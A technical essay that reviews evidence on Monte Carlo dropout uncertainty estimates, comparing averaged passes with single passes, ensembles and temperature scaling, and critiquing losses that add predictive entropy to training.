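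This guarantee does not extend to the deterministic pass, which is closer to the geometric mean of the stochastic passes than to their arithmetic mean. For these four passes, the arithmetic mean gives "cat" a probability of 0.65, with an entropy of 0.647. The geometric mean, rescaled so that the two classes sum to 1, gives 0.72, with an entropy of 0.591. The arithmetic mean has the lower expected cross-entropy if fewer than about 69% of such photographs show cats, and the geometric mean does if more do.

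Averaging usually lowers confidence in this way, and a standard approximation gives the size of the effect. Suppose that the logit for "cat" minus the logit for "dog" varies across passes like a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. Then

$$\bar p_{\text{cat}} \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

while the deterministic pass gives roughly σ(m). With m = 2 and v = 4, averaging divides the logit difference by 1.60 and lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.78.

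If v were the same for every input, averaging would divide every logit difference by roughly the same number. Temperature scaling can do this for a single pass by dividing all logits by one constant fitted on held-out data. With two classes, temperature scaling can repair calibration, but it doesn't change the ranking of inputs by uncertainty, so the uAUC stays the same.

Averaging can reorder inputs only if v differs between them. For example, suppose a second photograph has m = 1.5 and no variation between passes. The deterministic pass is more confident about the photograph above (0.88 against 0.82), but the averaged passes are more confident about the second (0.82 against 0.78). Such reordering helps if the passes disagree more on wrong predictions than the confidence of those predictions already implies. A lower ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that the passes add information about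 which predictions are wrong. Stronger evidence would be a better uAUC, or a lower cross-entropy than a temperature-scaled single pass.

With two classes, predictive entropy depends only on the confidence of the mean prediction, so the two rank inputs identically. Any additional information has to come from a measure of disagreement between passes, such as mutual information.

### The original experiments

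In their paper on the Bayesian interpretation of dropout, Gal and Ghahramani tested the quality of dropout's uncertainty estimates in three kinds of experiment, each with a different comparison.

The first experiment used about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on the earlier part of the series and predicted well beyond it. None of the models reproduced the periodic pattern. At a point far from the data, the deterministic pass predicted an implausible value of zero on the normalised scale. The mean of the averaged passes was also wrong, but their spread was wide. A Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of functions used as a reference, behaved similarly. The widening depended on the type of unit. With ReLU units, whose output can grow without limit, the spread increased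 away from the data. With tanh units, whose output levels off, the spread stayed bounded, and Gal and Ghahramani drew it at eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible.

This experiment compared repeated dropout passes with a single pass through the same network with dropout off, which is the right comparison for testing averaging. But the network was doing regression, so the single pass produced one number and no distribution. The experiment shows that repeated passes can supply a measure of uncertainty where there was none, but not that they improve on the softmax entropy a classifier already gets from one pass.

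The classification experiment did not compare averaged passes with a single deterministic pass. Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet on MNIST digits with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer, then ran 100 stochastic passes on each of 12 images of a digit 1 rotated in steps. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. On the ambiguous images in the middle, the probabilities varied from pass to pass across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. But the deterministic pass might also have had high entropy on these images.

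In their third experiment, Gal and Ghahramani compared dropout with an earlier variational method and with probabilistic backpropagation, another approximation to Bayesian inference, on ten regression data sets. They used small networks, mostly with 50 hidden units, and dropout rates of 0.05 and 0.005. Dropout had the best predictive log-likelihood on all ten data sets and the lowest or equal lowest error on all but one, a set of yacht measurements. These results support the claim that dropout competes well with the specialised Bayesian methods of the time.

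In the same paper, Gal and Ghahramani repeated the test on Boston house prices with a dropout rate of 0. The error rose from 2.97 to 3.07 and the log-likelihood fell from −2.46 to −2.59. This compares training with and without dropout on one data set, so it doesn't test averaged passes against a single pass. They also mention that averaging gave a lower error than the deterministic pass, but they give no figures, and the remark concerns accuracy, not uncertainty.

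### Ensembles as a rival

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed a simpler way to get several predictions, by training the same architecture several times from different random starting weights, and averaged the results. An ensemble of M networks needs M training runs, whereas Monte Carlo dropout needs one.

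For regression, each of their networks outputs a variance as well as a prediction, so it can express more noise for some inputs than for others. An appendix includes results for a single such network, which give a baseline without averaging. The table shows the negative log-likelihood on seven of the data sets. This is −ln of the probability density that the model gave to the true value, so lower is better.

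| Data set | Monte Carlo dropout | One network with a learned variance | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.46 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete strength | 3.04 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Energy efficiency | 1.99 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | −0.95 | −1.11 | −1.20 |
| Naval propulsion | −3.80 | −5.65 | −5.63 |
| Power plant | 2.80 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
| Protein structure | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.83 |

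One pass of one network clearly beats Monte Carlo dropout on three data sets and roughly ties with it on two more. This isn't a clean test of averaging either, because the single network learned a noise level for each input, while Gal and Ghahramani fitted one noise level per data set. But it does show that modelling the noise can matter more than averaging. (The dropout figures come from an early version of Gal and Ghahramani's paper, in which the error bars were 4.5 times too wide. Since 4.5 is about the square root of 20, the usual number of random splits, they had probably printed standard deviations instead of standard errors. The averages in the table are not affected.)

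For classification, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on MNIST. They used a dropout rate of 0.1 for the Monte Carlo version after finding that 0.5 did worse. They compared an ensemble of M networks with M stochastic passes. The ensemble made fewer errors and had a lower cross-entropy and a better Brier score, which is based on the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true label.

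Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then gave the digit classifiers images of letters. Since no digit is correct, a good classifier should have high predictive entropy. The ensemble's entropy rose quickly as they added networks. With Monte Carlo dropout it rose much more slowly, and for some letters it stayed near zero. They found the same difference when they tested house-number classifiers on photographs of animals and vehicles. A plausible reason is that thinned networks share weights and so tend to make the same mistakes, while separately trained networks can make different ones.

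### Shifted data

These results leave out the remedy that needs the least computation, a temperature-scaled single pass. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) included it in a large benchmark in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs and tested them on copies with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths. Their Monte Carlo dropout used 128 passes, with dropout before nearly every layer. One variant had dropout only before the last layer. The plain network was trained without dropout.

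The table gives the median score over the corrupted test sets. Lower is better throughout.

| Test | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Last-layer dropout | Dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.136 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, Brier score | 0.425 | 0.392 | 0.416 | 0.349 | 0.299 |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 1.120 | 0.871 | 1.086 | 0.771 | 0.653 |
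| ImageNet, ECE | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.071 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, Brier score | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.667 |
| ImageNet, cross-entropy | 2.912 | 2.837 | 2.858 | 3.046 | 2.446 |

On CIFAR-10, dropout lowers the median ECE from 0.127 to 0.034. Temperature scaling achieves 84% of that improvement with one pass, reaching 0.049. Dropout still has a better Brier score and cross-entropy than temperature scaling, so its benefit here goes beyond rescaling. The benchmark doesn't include a deterministic pass of the dropout network, so we can't tell how much of this remaining advantage comes from averaging and how much from training with dropout.

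On ImageNet, dropout again has a much better ECE than the plain network, but its Brier score and cross-entropy are worse. The Brier score depends both on calibration and on how well the predictions separate one case from another, so dropout probably improved the calibration but lost some of the separation. Ovadia and colleagues did not tune the settings for ImageNet as they did for the other data sets, and a better dropout rate might have avoided the loss. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) similarly found that when a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image, higher dropout rates gave better calibration but worse predictions.

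Dropout applied only before the last layer did little on CIFAR-10, where its ECE was slightly worse than the plain network's. On ImageNet it gave modest improvements. Ovadia and colleagues found that it did badly on text, making more confident mistakes than the plain network, especially on unfamiliar documents. The rotated-digit experiment also used this placement.

One part of the benchmark does hold the network fixed. When Ovadia and colleagues increased the number of passes on blurred CIFAR-10 images, the full dropout network's Brier score improved, mostly within the first five passes. More passes would probably not have changed the comparison, since *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a study of two-class problems, found no significant difference between 50, 200 and 500 passes. But the baseline here is a single stochastic pass, which averaging should beat anyway by the convexity argument.

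The benchmark's strongest evidence for dropout comes from predicting ad clicks. Ovadia and colleagues simulated change over time by replacing some input categories with random ones. On the altered data, median cross-entropy was 0.788 for the plain network, 0.829 with temperature scaling, 0.577 with dropout and 0.552 for the ensemble. Temperature scaling did worse than the plain network because the constant it learned on the original data was wrong for the altered data. Averaging is more flexible because the spread between passes can change with the input.

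That flexibility does not always produce higher entropy where it should. When Ovadia and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 classifiers on photographs of house numbers, temperature scaling produced higher entropy than every other method, including dropout and ensembles.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier assigns it to the wrong class with high confidence. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, asked which measure of uncertainty should reveal such inputs. Their working hypothesis was that adversarial images lie away from natural ones, in regions where the training data do not determine the network's behaviour. Different plausible networks should then disagree, and mutual information should be high. Predictive entropy should be high too, but it is also high for a handwritten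 digit that could be a 1 or a 7, so a detector based on entropy would also flag harmless ambiguous images.

The same paper explains why neither measure is safe against attack. Attacks work by raising the probability of one wrong class or lowering that of the right one, which tends to lower the entropy too. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, which is never negative, so it cannot exceed predictive entropy. If an attack gives one of two classes a mean probability of 0.99, the predictive entropy is 0.056 nats, and the mutual information is at most that. Averaging may still help against an attack on the deterministic pass, if some of the thinned networks still classify the altered image correctly. An attacker who targets the mean prediction can remove that advantage.

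Smith and Gal also looked for places where dropout's uncertainty was too low. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to points in a small space and can turn any point back into an image. When they plotted the mutual information over this space for images of digits, they found gaps in the uncertainty, which they interpreted as dropout failing to capture the full Bayesian uncertainty. They proposed ensembles of dropout networks as a remedy. However, they found dropout useful for detecting attacks on a more realistic set of cat and dog photographs. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks on Embedded and Analog Computing Platforms* (2025) still lists frequent underestimates of epistemic uncertainty among the weaknesses of Monte Carlo dropout.

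### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies include single-pass baselines more often, but not always in a form that answers the question. *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gardoș, 2026) has one of the better designs. It uses two image classifiers that separate real political photographs from generated ones, and compares a deterministic pass, a single stochastic pass, 20 averaged passes, temperature scaling and an ensemble of five networks. Including the single stochastic pass separates the effect of adding noise from that of averaging passes. Gardoș also tests whether uncertainty identifies errors among predictions with similar confidence, and reports that how much it adds to confidence in practice depends on the confidence range. The main test set has only 600 images, so an accurate classifier will make few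 errors, and differences in how the methods rank them will be hard to measure.

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports a much larger effect in networks that outline regions in images by classifying each pixel. Replacing a single pass with Monte Carlo dropout reduced the ECE from 0.245 to 0.038 and raised the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions, from 0.736 to 0.764. The paper attributes the high ECE of the single pass to probabilities close to 0 or 1, where averaging should help most. Averaging over transformed copies of the image gave comparable improvements, so the benefit was not specific to dropout.

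The same paper gives the single pass a score of exactly 0.500, chance level, for detecting errors, because it did not compute the single pass's entropy. A single pass gives every pixel a probability, and the entropy of that probability could have been scored in the same way as the dropout entropy. The paper is therefore wrong to argue that no meaningful uncertainty estimate exists without several passes, and to conclude that uncertainty estimation requires randomness at test time.

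In *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026) compared entropy with and without dropout. They tested two detectors of an irregular heart rhythm on simulated wrist-sensor signals with disturbances such as device movement. For both detectors, entropy was lowest without dropout, higher at a dropout rate of 0.5 and highest at 0.8. Averaging more varied passes should raise entropy, but they did not test whether the higher entropies were better at identifying errors. Higher entropy alone is not an improvement, since entropy can rise on correct predictions as well as wrong ones.

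*Effective Resistance and Graph Neural Network Reliability in Tissue-Specific Interactomes* (Shen, 2026) reports a result that initially appears to support single-pass entropy. Shen trained graph neural networks, which base each protein's prediction partly on the proteins it interacts with, to predict 121 yes-or-no labels about protein function, then measured the Spearman rank correlation between several uncertainty scores and the loss on each protein.

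| Score | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.844 | 0.868 | 0.891 |
| Dropout variance | 0.300 | 0.449 | 0.529 |
| Average distance of the probabilities from 0.5 | −0.853 | −0.884 | −0.911 |

Entropy tracked the loss far better than dropout variance did. But the entropy did not come from one pass. Shen averaged 20 stochastic passes for all the predictive quantities, so the table compares two ways of summarising the same passes. The entropy describes their mean, and the variance describes their disagreement. (Smith and Gal show that this variance is, up to a constant factor, the first term in a series expansion of mutual information.)

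The table suggests that most of the useful information was in the mean prediction. The distance from 0.5, which is also a function of the mean, did slightly better than entropy. (Its correlation is negative because it measures confidence.) Shen attributes the weakness of the variance to the fact that it peaks at probabilities near 0.5, while the highest losses come from confident mistakes. This can't be the whole explanation, because entropy also peaks at 0.5. Shen's paper gives a more likely explanation elsewhere, which is that a calibrated model's expected cross-entropy equals its entropy, so the two should rise and fall together. The entropy of a deterministic pass might have done about as well, but the table has no column for it.

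*Knowing When to Defer* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) found disagreement between passes useful in networks that predict whether a student will answer the next mathematics question correctly. Sending the 20% of predictions with the highest dropout variance to a teacher raised accuracy on the rest by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points. Dropout variance improved the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well predictions separate right from wrong answers, by 2.0 to 2.4 points. This was about five times the improvement from a standard psychometric model based on the student's ability and two properties of the question.

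The psychometric model is a weak baseline because it lacks most of the information the networks have. Mitton and colleagues acknowledge that a temperature-scaled softmax or an ensemble would be a stronger test, but they ran neither. They also found that question difficulty, student ability and similar features explain at most 23% of the variation in mutual information, and they attribute the rest to knowledge that only a method like Monte Carlo dropout can reveal. But the features did not include the network's own single-pass confidence, which might explain much of the remaining variation.

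*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) also compares dropout with ensembles, using networks trained to predict how a steel bumper beam deforms in a crash. One network learned its dropout rates during training, and its band of two standard deviations over 50 passes contained the true movement at every time step of all five test simulations. Chavare concludes that dropout gave better-calibrated bands and a ten-network ensemble gave more accurate predictions. Full coverage is weak evidence of good calibration, however, because a band of this width should contain about 95% of the values, and a band can reach 100% by being too wide. Chavare also sees some correspondence between the width of the band and the error. The worst-predicted simulation had the widest band, but across all five the correlation between average width and error is only 0.03.

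In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) tested dropout, ensembles and a Gaussian process method on car aerodynamics, and ran further tests on airfoils and crashes. The methods' ranking changed with the data set and the criterion. On the car data, all three generally gave higher uncertainty where the errors were larger, and rescaling on held-out data brought the coverage of their intervals close to the intended level. So even estimates that rank errors well may need a correction similar to temperature scaling for a single pass.

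### When averaging helps, does nothing or misleads

Averaging usually lowers confidence, so it is most likely to improve calibration when the deterministic pass is overconfident, as it was in the segmentation study. If the network is already underconfident, lowering its confidence further makes calibration worse. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction for Architecture-Agnostic Brain Tumor MRI Triage* (2026) describes underconfident networks trained with label smoothing, which discourages high confidence by setting the target for the true class below 1. Temperature scaling sharpened their predictions and reduced the ECE of a single pass from 0.066–0.072 to 0.016–0.020. Hekler and colleagues found that recent pretrained image models are often underconfident on ordinary photographs too, so this situation may be common.

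The averaged entropy can be useful for ranking even when calibration is poor. In the same brain-scan study, accuracy was about 98% after the networks set aside the 5% of scans with the highest entropy, while a confidence score that needed only one pass had failed on this task. To decide which scans a doctor should see first, a user needs only the order of the entropies.

Averaging makes almost no difference if the passes hardly vary. A network with no dropout layers gives the same result on every pass. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mention residual networks as an example of an architecture without dropout. The lack of dropout layers is easy to overlook, because software that switches on "all dropout layers" will run without an error on a network that has none. Averaging also adds nothing to the ranking if the passes vary by a similar amount on every input. Comparing the uAUC of the averaged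 entropy with that of the deterministic entropy on held-out data would reveal this, and requires one additional pass per input.

Low entropy is most misleading when the network is consistently wrong. Tangsali and colleagues point out that the spread between passes doesn't measure distance from the training data, so it isn't guaranteed to grow on unfamiliar inputs. The passes can also all give the same wrong answer because the network has learned a false pattern. *SECURE-AI* (2026) found this in a system that detects coughs in sound recordings. Over 20 passes, average predictive entropy was lower for wrong predictions (0.451) than for correct ones (0.571). On one collection of recordings, keeping only the least uncertain half of the predictions lowered accuracy by 17.8 percentage points.

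*SECURE-AI* attributes the failure to stable, reproducible errors, which recur across passes. Since the predictive entropy was low too, the individual passes must also have been confident. The mean prediction closely matched the standard single-pass prediction, so the entropy of one pass would probably have been misleadingly low as well. A training method that accepted this network's low-entropy predictions as targets would have selected a disproportionate share of the network's mistakes.

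## Adding the entropy to the loss for every example

The most direct way to train on predictive entropy is to add it to the usual loss. For a batch of B labelled examples, this gives

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Bigl[-\ln \bar p_{b,y_b} + \lambda\, H(\bar p_b)\Bigr]$$

where p̄_b is the mean prediction for example b over T stochastic passes, y_b is its true class and λ is the weight of the entropy term. A positive λ lowers the entropy of every example, including those the network gets wrong. Shamsi and colleagues set λ to 1. An older method, the confidence penalty, has a negative λ and so rewards entropy. Which sign helps depends largely on whether the network is too confident or not confident enough to begin with.

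### The gradient of the entropy

Gradient descent needs to know how the entropy changes with each logit. For a single pass the answer is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k\,(\ln p_k + H)$$

The bracket is zero when p_k equals e^(−H), so lowering the entropy raises the logits of classes with probabilities above e^(−H) and lowers the rest. For the photograph from the first section, the predicted probabilities are 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox. Their entropy is 0.83, which puts the cut-off at 0.44. The gradient is −0.28 for cat and 0.14 for each of the others, so a gradient descent step raises the probability of cat. The true label does not appear in the formula, so the step would be the same if the animal were a fox.

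The gradient nearly vanishes for very confident predictions. With probabilities of 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, its largest component is 0.014, about a twentieth of the value above. The gradient is zero when the classes are equally likely, because entropy is then at its maximum. The term has the most effect on moderately confident predictions, and with two classes its gradient is largest at a confidence of 0.82.

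With T passes, the network first averages the predictions and then computes one entropy, and the chain rule sends a share of the gradient back through each pass:

$$\frac{\partial H(\bar p)}{\partial z_{t,k}} = -\frac{p_{t,k}}{T}\,(\ln \bar p_k + C_t), \qquad C_t = -\sum_{j} p_{t,j} \ln \bar p_j$$

All the passes share the same weights, so their update is the sum of these contributions. The software normally has to keep the intermediate results of every pass until it has computed the gradient, so memory use grows with T, as does computing time.

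### The entropy of the mean and the mean of the entropies

A loss could instead contain the expected entropy, which is the mean of the single-pass entropies. The two losses have different effects when passes disagree. For the earlier photograph, four passes gave "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.15. Their mean is 0.65, so lowering the entropy of the mean pushes every pass towards "cat", including the fourth. Lowering the mean of the entropies pushes each pass towards the class to which it already gives the higher probability, so the fourth pass moves further towards "dog".

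Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy. If each pass could change its logits independently, a small gradient step to minimize expected entropy would reduce it about ten times as fast as predictive entropy, so mutual information would rise. In the same setting, a small step to minimize predictive entropy would reduce mutual information.

Lowering the entropy of the mean thus trains the passes to agree, which may remove some of the disagreement that Monte Carlo dropout is supposed to measure. Agreement is reasonable on a training example whose label leaves no doubt about the correct answer, but because the passes share weights, it can carry over to unfamiliar inputs, where it is a problem.

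Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, compared the two kinds of entropy in a related setting. They adapted image classifiers to one unlabelled test photograph at a time, and averaged over randomly altered copies of it instead of over dropout masks. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the original network had an error of 22.5%. Minimising the entropy of the mean reduced this to 19.6%, and minimising the mean of the entropies reduced it to 20.0%. On a set of unusually hard photographs, the error was 69.8% with the entropy of the mean and 69.7% with the mean of the entropies. The choice made little difference to accuracy, and these tests did not measure the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

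Zhang and colleagues also tried using the average cross-entropy between pairs of predictions as an objective, which was meant to reward agreement without rewarding confidence. But the cross-entropy between two identical predictions is their entropy, so agreement between confident predictions still scores better than agreement between uncertain ones.

### The loss of Shamsi and colleagues

The training procedure that Shamsi and colleagues proposed in 2021 is short:

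1. Run the training examples through the network several times with dropout on.
2. Compute the predictive entropy of each example.
3. Add the mean of these entropies to the cross-entropy, with equal weight.
4. Update the weights by gradient descent, and repeat.

They wanted to reduce the overlap between the entropies of correct and wrong predictions, so that a user could flag the wrong ones. They tested the loss on two artificial problems, including "two moons", where the network has to separate two interlocking crescents of points. The network had hidden layers of 64 and 16 units. They also tried a loss with the ECE in place of the entropy. The table gives the averages they report for two moons over 100 runs with fresh training and test sets.

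| Loss | Mean entropy, correct | Mean entropy, wrong | Gap | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.110 | 0.468 | 0.358 | 98.333 |
| Cross-entropy plus ECE | 0.084 | 0.455 | 0.372 | 98.667 |
| Cross-entropy plus entropy | 0.069 | 0.470 | 0.401 | 98.333 |

The entropy term widened the gap by 0.043, with 0.041 coming from greater confidence in correct predictions. Entropy on the wrong predictions barely changed. Shamsi and colleagues also report a lower ECE with both new losses on both problems.

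The entropy gap between correct and wrong predictions can widen without entropy separating them any better. Suppose a correct prediction has a logit difference of 3 between the two classes, and a wrong one has a difference of 0.8. Their entropies are 0.19 and 0.62. Multiplying both differences by 1.5 changes the entropies to 0.06 and 0.54, so the gap grows from 0.43 to 0.48, but the uAUC stays the same, as with temperature scaling.

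The network also seems to have made only four or five errors. All three accuracies are multiples of 1/300, which would be a strange coincidence if they were averages over 100 random runs. They look more like the result of one run with 300 test points.

### What the term does to wrong predictions

No term in the loss raises the entropy of wrong predictions. The entropy term pushes a wrong prediction further towards the wrong class, while the cross-entropy pushes it towards the correct one. Whether the network can still learn depends on the relative strength of the two.

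With two classes, let p be the probability of the true class. The pushes on the logit difference in favour of the true class are

$$\underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{cross-entropy}} \quad\text{and}\quad \underbrace{\lambda\,p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}_{\text{entropy term}}$$

The second is negative when p is below 0.5. At λ = 1 they compare as follows:

| Probability of the true class | Push from cross-entropy | Push from entropy | Total |
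|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | −0.007 | 0.992 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | −0.198 | 0.702 |
| 0.22 | 0.780 | −0.217 | 0.563 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.198 | 0.298 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.008 |

The total push equals (1 − p)(1 − λ p ln((1 − p)/p)), where p ln((1 − p)/p) has a maximum of 0.278 at p = 0.218. At λ = 1, the entropy term therefore weakens the correction of an error by at most 28%, so cross-entropy outweighs it at every value of p.

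The correction can reverse once λ exceeds 1/0.278, or about 3.59. At λ = 5, it reverses for true-class probabilities between 0.083 and 0.367. The loss is 4.26 when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.30, and 3.92 when the probability is 0.083. Starting from 0.30, gradient descent on this example alone would therefore lower the probability to 0.083 and stop there.

The bottom of the table shows a more lasting effect. On an example that the network classifies with a probability of 0.999, the total push is about eight times that of cross-entropy alone. Large networks already scale up their logits after they have learned the training set, and the entropy term speeds this up.

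Unlimited data would not fix this, because the entropy term moves the minimum of the expected loss away from the true probabilities. If 80% of a group of indistinguishable images show cats, the prediction that minimises the loss at λ = 1 is 0.95 instead of 0.80. For a share of 60% it is 0.82, and for 90% it is 0.98. A network that minimised this loss perfectly would therefore be overconfident about every ambiguous input.

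Methods that minimise entropy without labels show the effect of the entropy term when no cross-entropy term counteracts it. In *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) examined a method that adapts CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to each test image by lowering the entropy of the average prediction over altered copies of that image. Over ten data sets, mean accuracy rose from 63.41% to 64.62%, but mean ECE rose from 4.67% to 11.67%. Calibration worsened on every data set except one, a set of object photographs on which CLIP was already 93% accurate.

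Choi and colleagues replaced the entropy with the KL divergence between the average prediction and the prediction on the original image, after sharpening the confident copies and softening the others. This allows an uncertain average to stay uncertain. Accuracy rose further, to 65.71%, and the ECE fell to 3.65%.

Results are similar when a network keeps adapting over a stream of test images. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that entropy minimisation tripled the calibration error on noisy CIFAR-10 images. *COME* (2024) reports that uncertainty dropped quickly, while the false positive rate fell briefly and then rose. When Zhang and colleagues let their networks adapt continually, the networks tended to end up predicting the same label for every image with full confidence. The labels in Shamsi and colleagues' loss prevent that collapse, but not the overconfidence on ambiguous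 inputs.

### Rewarding entropy instead

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) used the opposite sign in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*. Their confidence penalty subtracts a positive weight β times the entropy from the cross-entropy. They regarded very confident predictions on the training set as a symptom of overfitting and wanted to stop the network from putting all its probability on one class.

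The penalty limits how far apart the logits can move. In the two-class case, the push towards the true class becomes (1 − p)(1 − β p ln(p/(1 − p))), which reverses when p passes 0.78 for β = 1, or 0.99995 for β = 0.1. The penalty also shifts the best prediction for ambiguous inputs, this time towards underconfidence. For the images of which 80% show cats, the best prediction is 0.66 at β = 1 and 0.78 at β = 0.1.

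The confidence penalty is closely related to label smoothing. Apart from constants, the penalty is the KL divergence from the network's prediction to the uniform distribution, and label smoothing adds the divergence in the other direction.

Pereyra and colleagues chose β separately for each task. Lower numbers in the table are better, except for translation. The baseline networks all use dropout. The two penalties replaced dropout in the digit test and were added to it in the other tests.

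| Task and measure | Baseline | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, error (%) | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, error (%) | 7.04 | 6.89 | 6.77 | 0.1 |
| English text, perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 | 2.0 |
| Speech sounds, error (%) | 23.2 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 1.0 |
| English to German, BLEU | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.4 | 2.5 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, and BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with reference translations. The gains are mostly small, and on CIFAR-10 the penalty gave no benefit once training included altered copies of the images. The scores measure the quality of the predictions and do not assess the uncertainty. Still, they show that pushing entropy up on every example can improve a classifier on new data, even though it makes the training labels harder to fit.

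A network has to become more confident early in training in order to learn, so Pereyra and colleagues suggest strengthening the penalty over time, or applying it only when the entropy H is below a threshold Γ. The second version should add β max(0, Γ − H) to the loss, but their printed formula subtracts this term, which would reward low entropy. In early experiments the threshold sped up training, though it is another setting to choose.

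### Later tests of the entropy term

Supporters of the positive sign have since tested it on medical images. In *A novel uncertainty-aware deep learning technique with an application on skin cancer*, Shamsi, Asgharnezhad and colleagues (2023) used HAM10000, a set of 10,015 skin lesion images. A pretrained network extracted features from each image, and a small network with dropout classified them. On average over six splits of the data, adding the entropy term raised the uA from 70.42% to 81.93% and lowered the ECE from 6.97% to 2.48%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 84.95% to 85.39%.

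The gain in uA is less impressive than it looks. Marking every prediction certain would have given a uA of 85.39%, higher than the trained network's. Mean entropy fell from 0.33 to 0.18 on correct predictions and from 0.59 to 0.48 on wrong ones. With a fixed threshold, a general fall in entropy moves many correct predictions into the "certain" group, so the uA rises towards the accuracy even if the ranking of predictions by entropy stays the same.

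The lower ECE is better evidence. Raising confidence on every example improves calibration only if confidence was too low before, so the original network was probably underconfident. This is plausible because averaging over dropout passes usually lowers confidence, and the entropy term would offset that.

The same loss appears in Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*. In the notation used here, both papers write it as

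$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Bigl[\mathrm{BCE}\bigl(y_b,\ \arg\max_k \bar p_{b,k}\bigr) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_{b,t})\Bigr]$$

where BCE is the cross-entropy for two classes. This formula cannot be quite what the networks minimised. The argmax returns the number of the most probable class, 0 or 1, where cross-entropy needs a probability. The result is zero for a correct prediction and infinite for a wrong one. A small change in the weights usually leaves the argmax unchanged, so it has no useful gradient, and the labels could not guide the training. Yet networks trained with the entropy term told cats from dogs with up to 98% accuracy. The code probably used the mean probability itself.

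The entropy term has also changed since 2021. It now sums the entropies of the separate passes, so it acts on expected entropy and does not directly reward agreement between passes. The sum is not divided by the number of passes, T, so the term's effective weight is T. With 50 passes giving identical predictions, minimizing the loss would worsen any error with a true-class probability between about 0.004 and 0.49, which covers nearly all errors.

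The loss penalises entropy on every example equally, so any contrast between right and wrong predictions has to come from the cross-entropy. Asgharnezhad and colleagues write that the loss "ensures that incorrect predictions exhibit high PE" (predictive entropy), but no part of the formula does this.

They tested the entropy term alone and in combination with three automatic searches over the dropout rates and the sizes of two hidden layers. Their main data set consists of 7,135 heart scans, some of which show myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. These are the results with features from ResNet50, a pretrained image network:

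| Training | Accuracy (%) | uA (%) | ECE (%) | Mean entropy, correct | Mean entropy, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 97.13 | 94.25 | 1.97 | 0.139 | 0.395 |
| With entropy term | 97.06 | 94.81 | 2.81 | 0.157 | 0.428 |
| Entropy term, grey wolf search | 98.60 | 98.18 | 0.80 | 0.020 | 0.234 |
| Entropy term, Bayesian search | 98.25 | 98.53 | 1.09 | 0.013 | 0.348 |
| Entropy term, particle swarm search | 98.39 | 98.32 | 1.16 | 0.016 | 0.222 |

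The entropy term alone did little. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 1,427 scans, a fifth of the total. The rise in uA would then amount to eight scans. Calibration got worse, and mean entropy rose on both correct and wrong predictions, although the term penalises entropy. Chance differences between training runs may well be larger than the effect of the term.

Results on the other data sets were also mixed. Across seven combinations of real data and feature extractor, the entropy term raised the uA in three, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in two. The ECE fell in four and rose in three. One of the seven used breast tumour measurements, where the accuracies correspond to one or two errors among 114 cases, too few to judge an uncertainty estimate.

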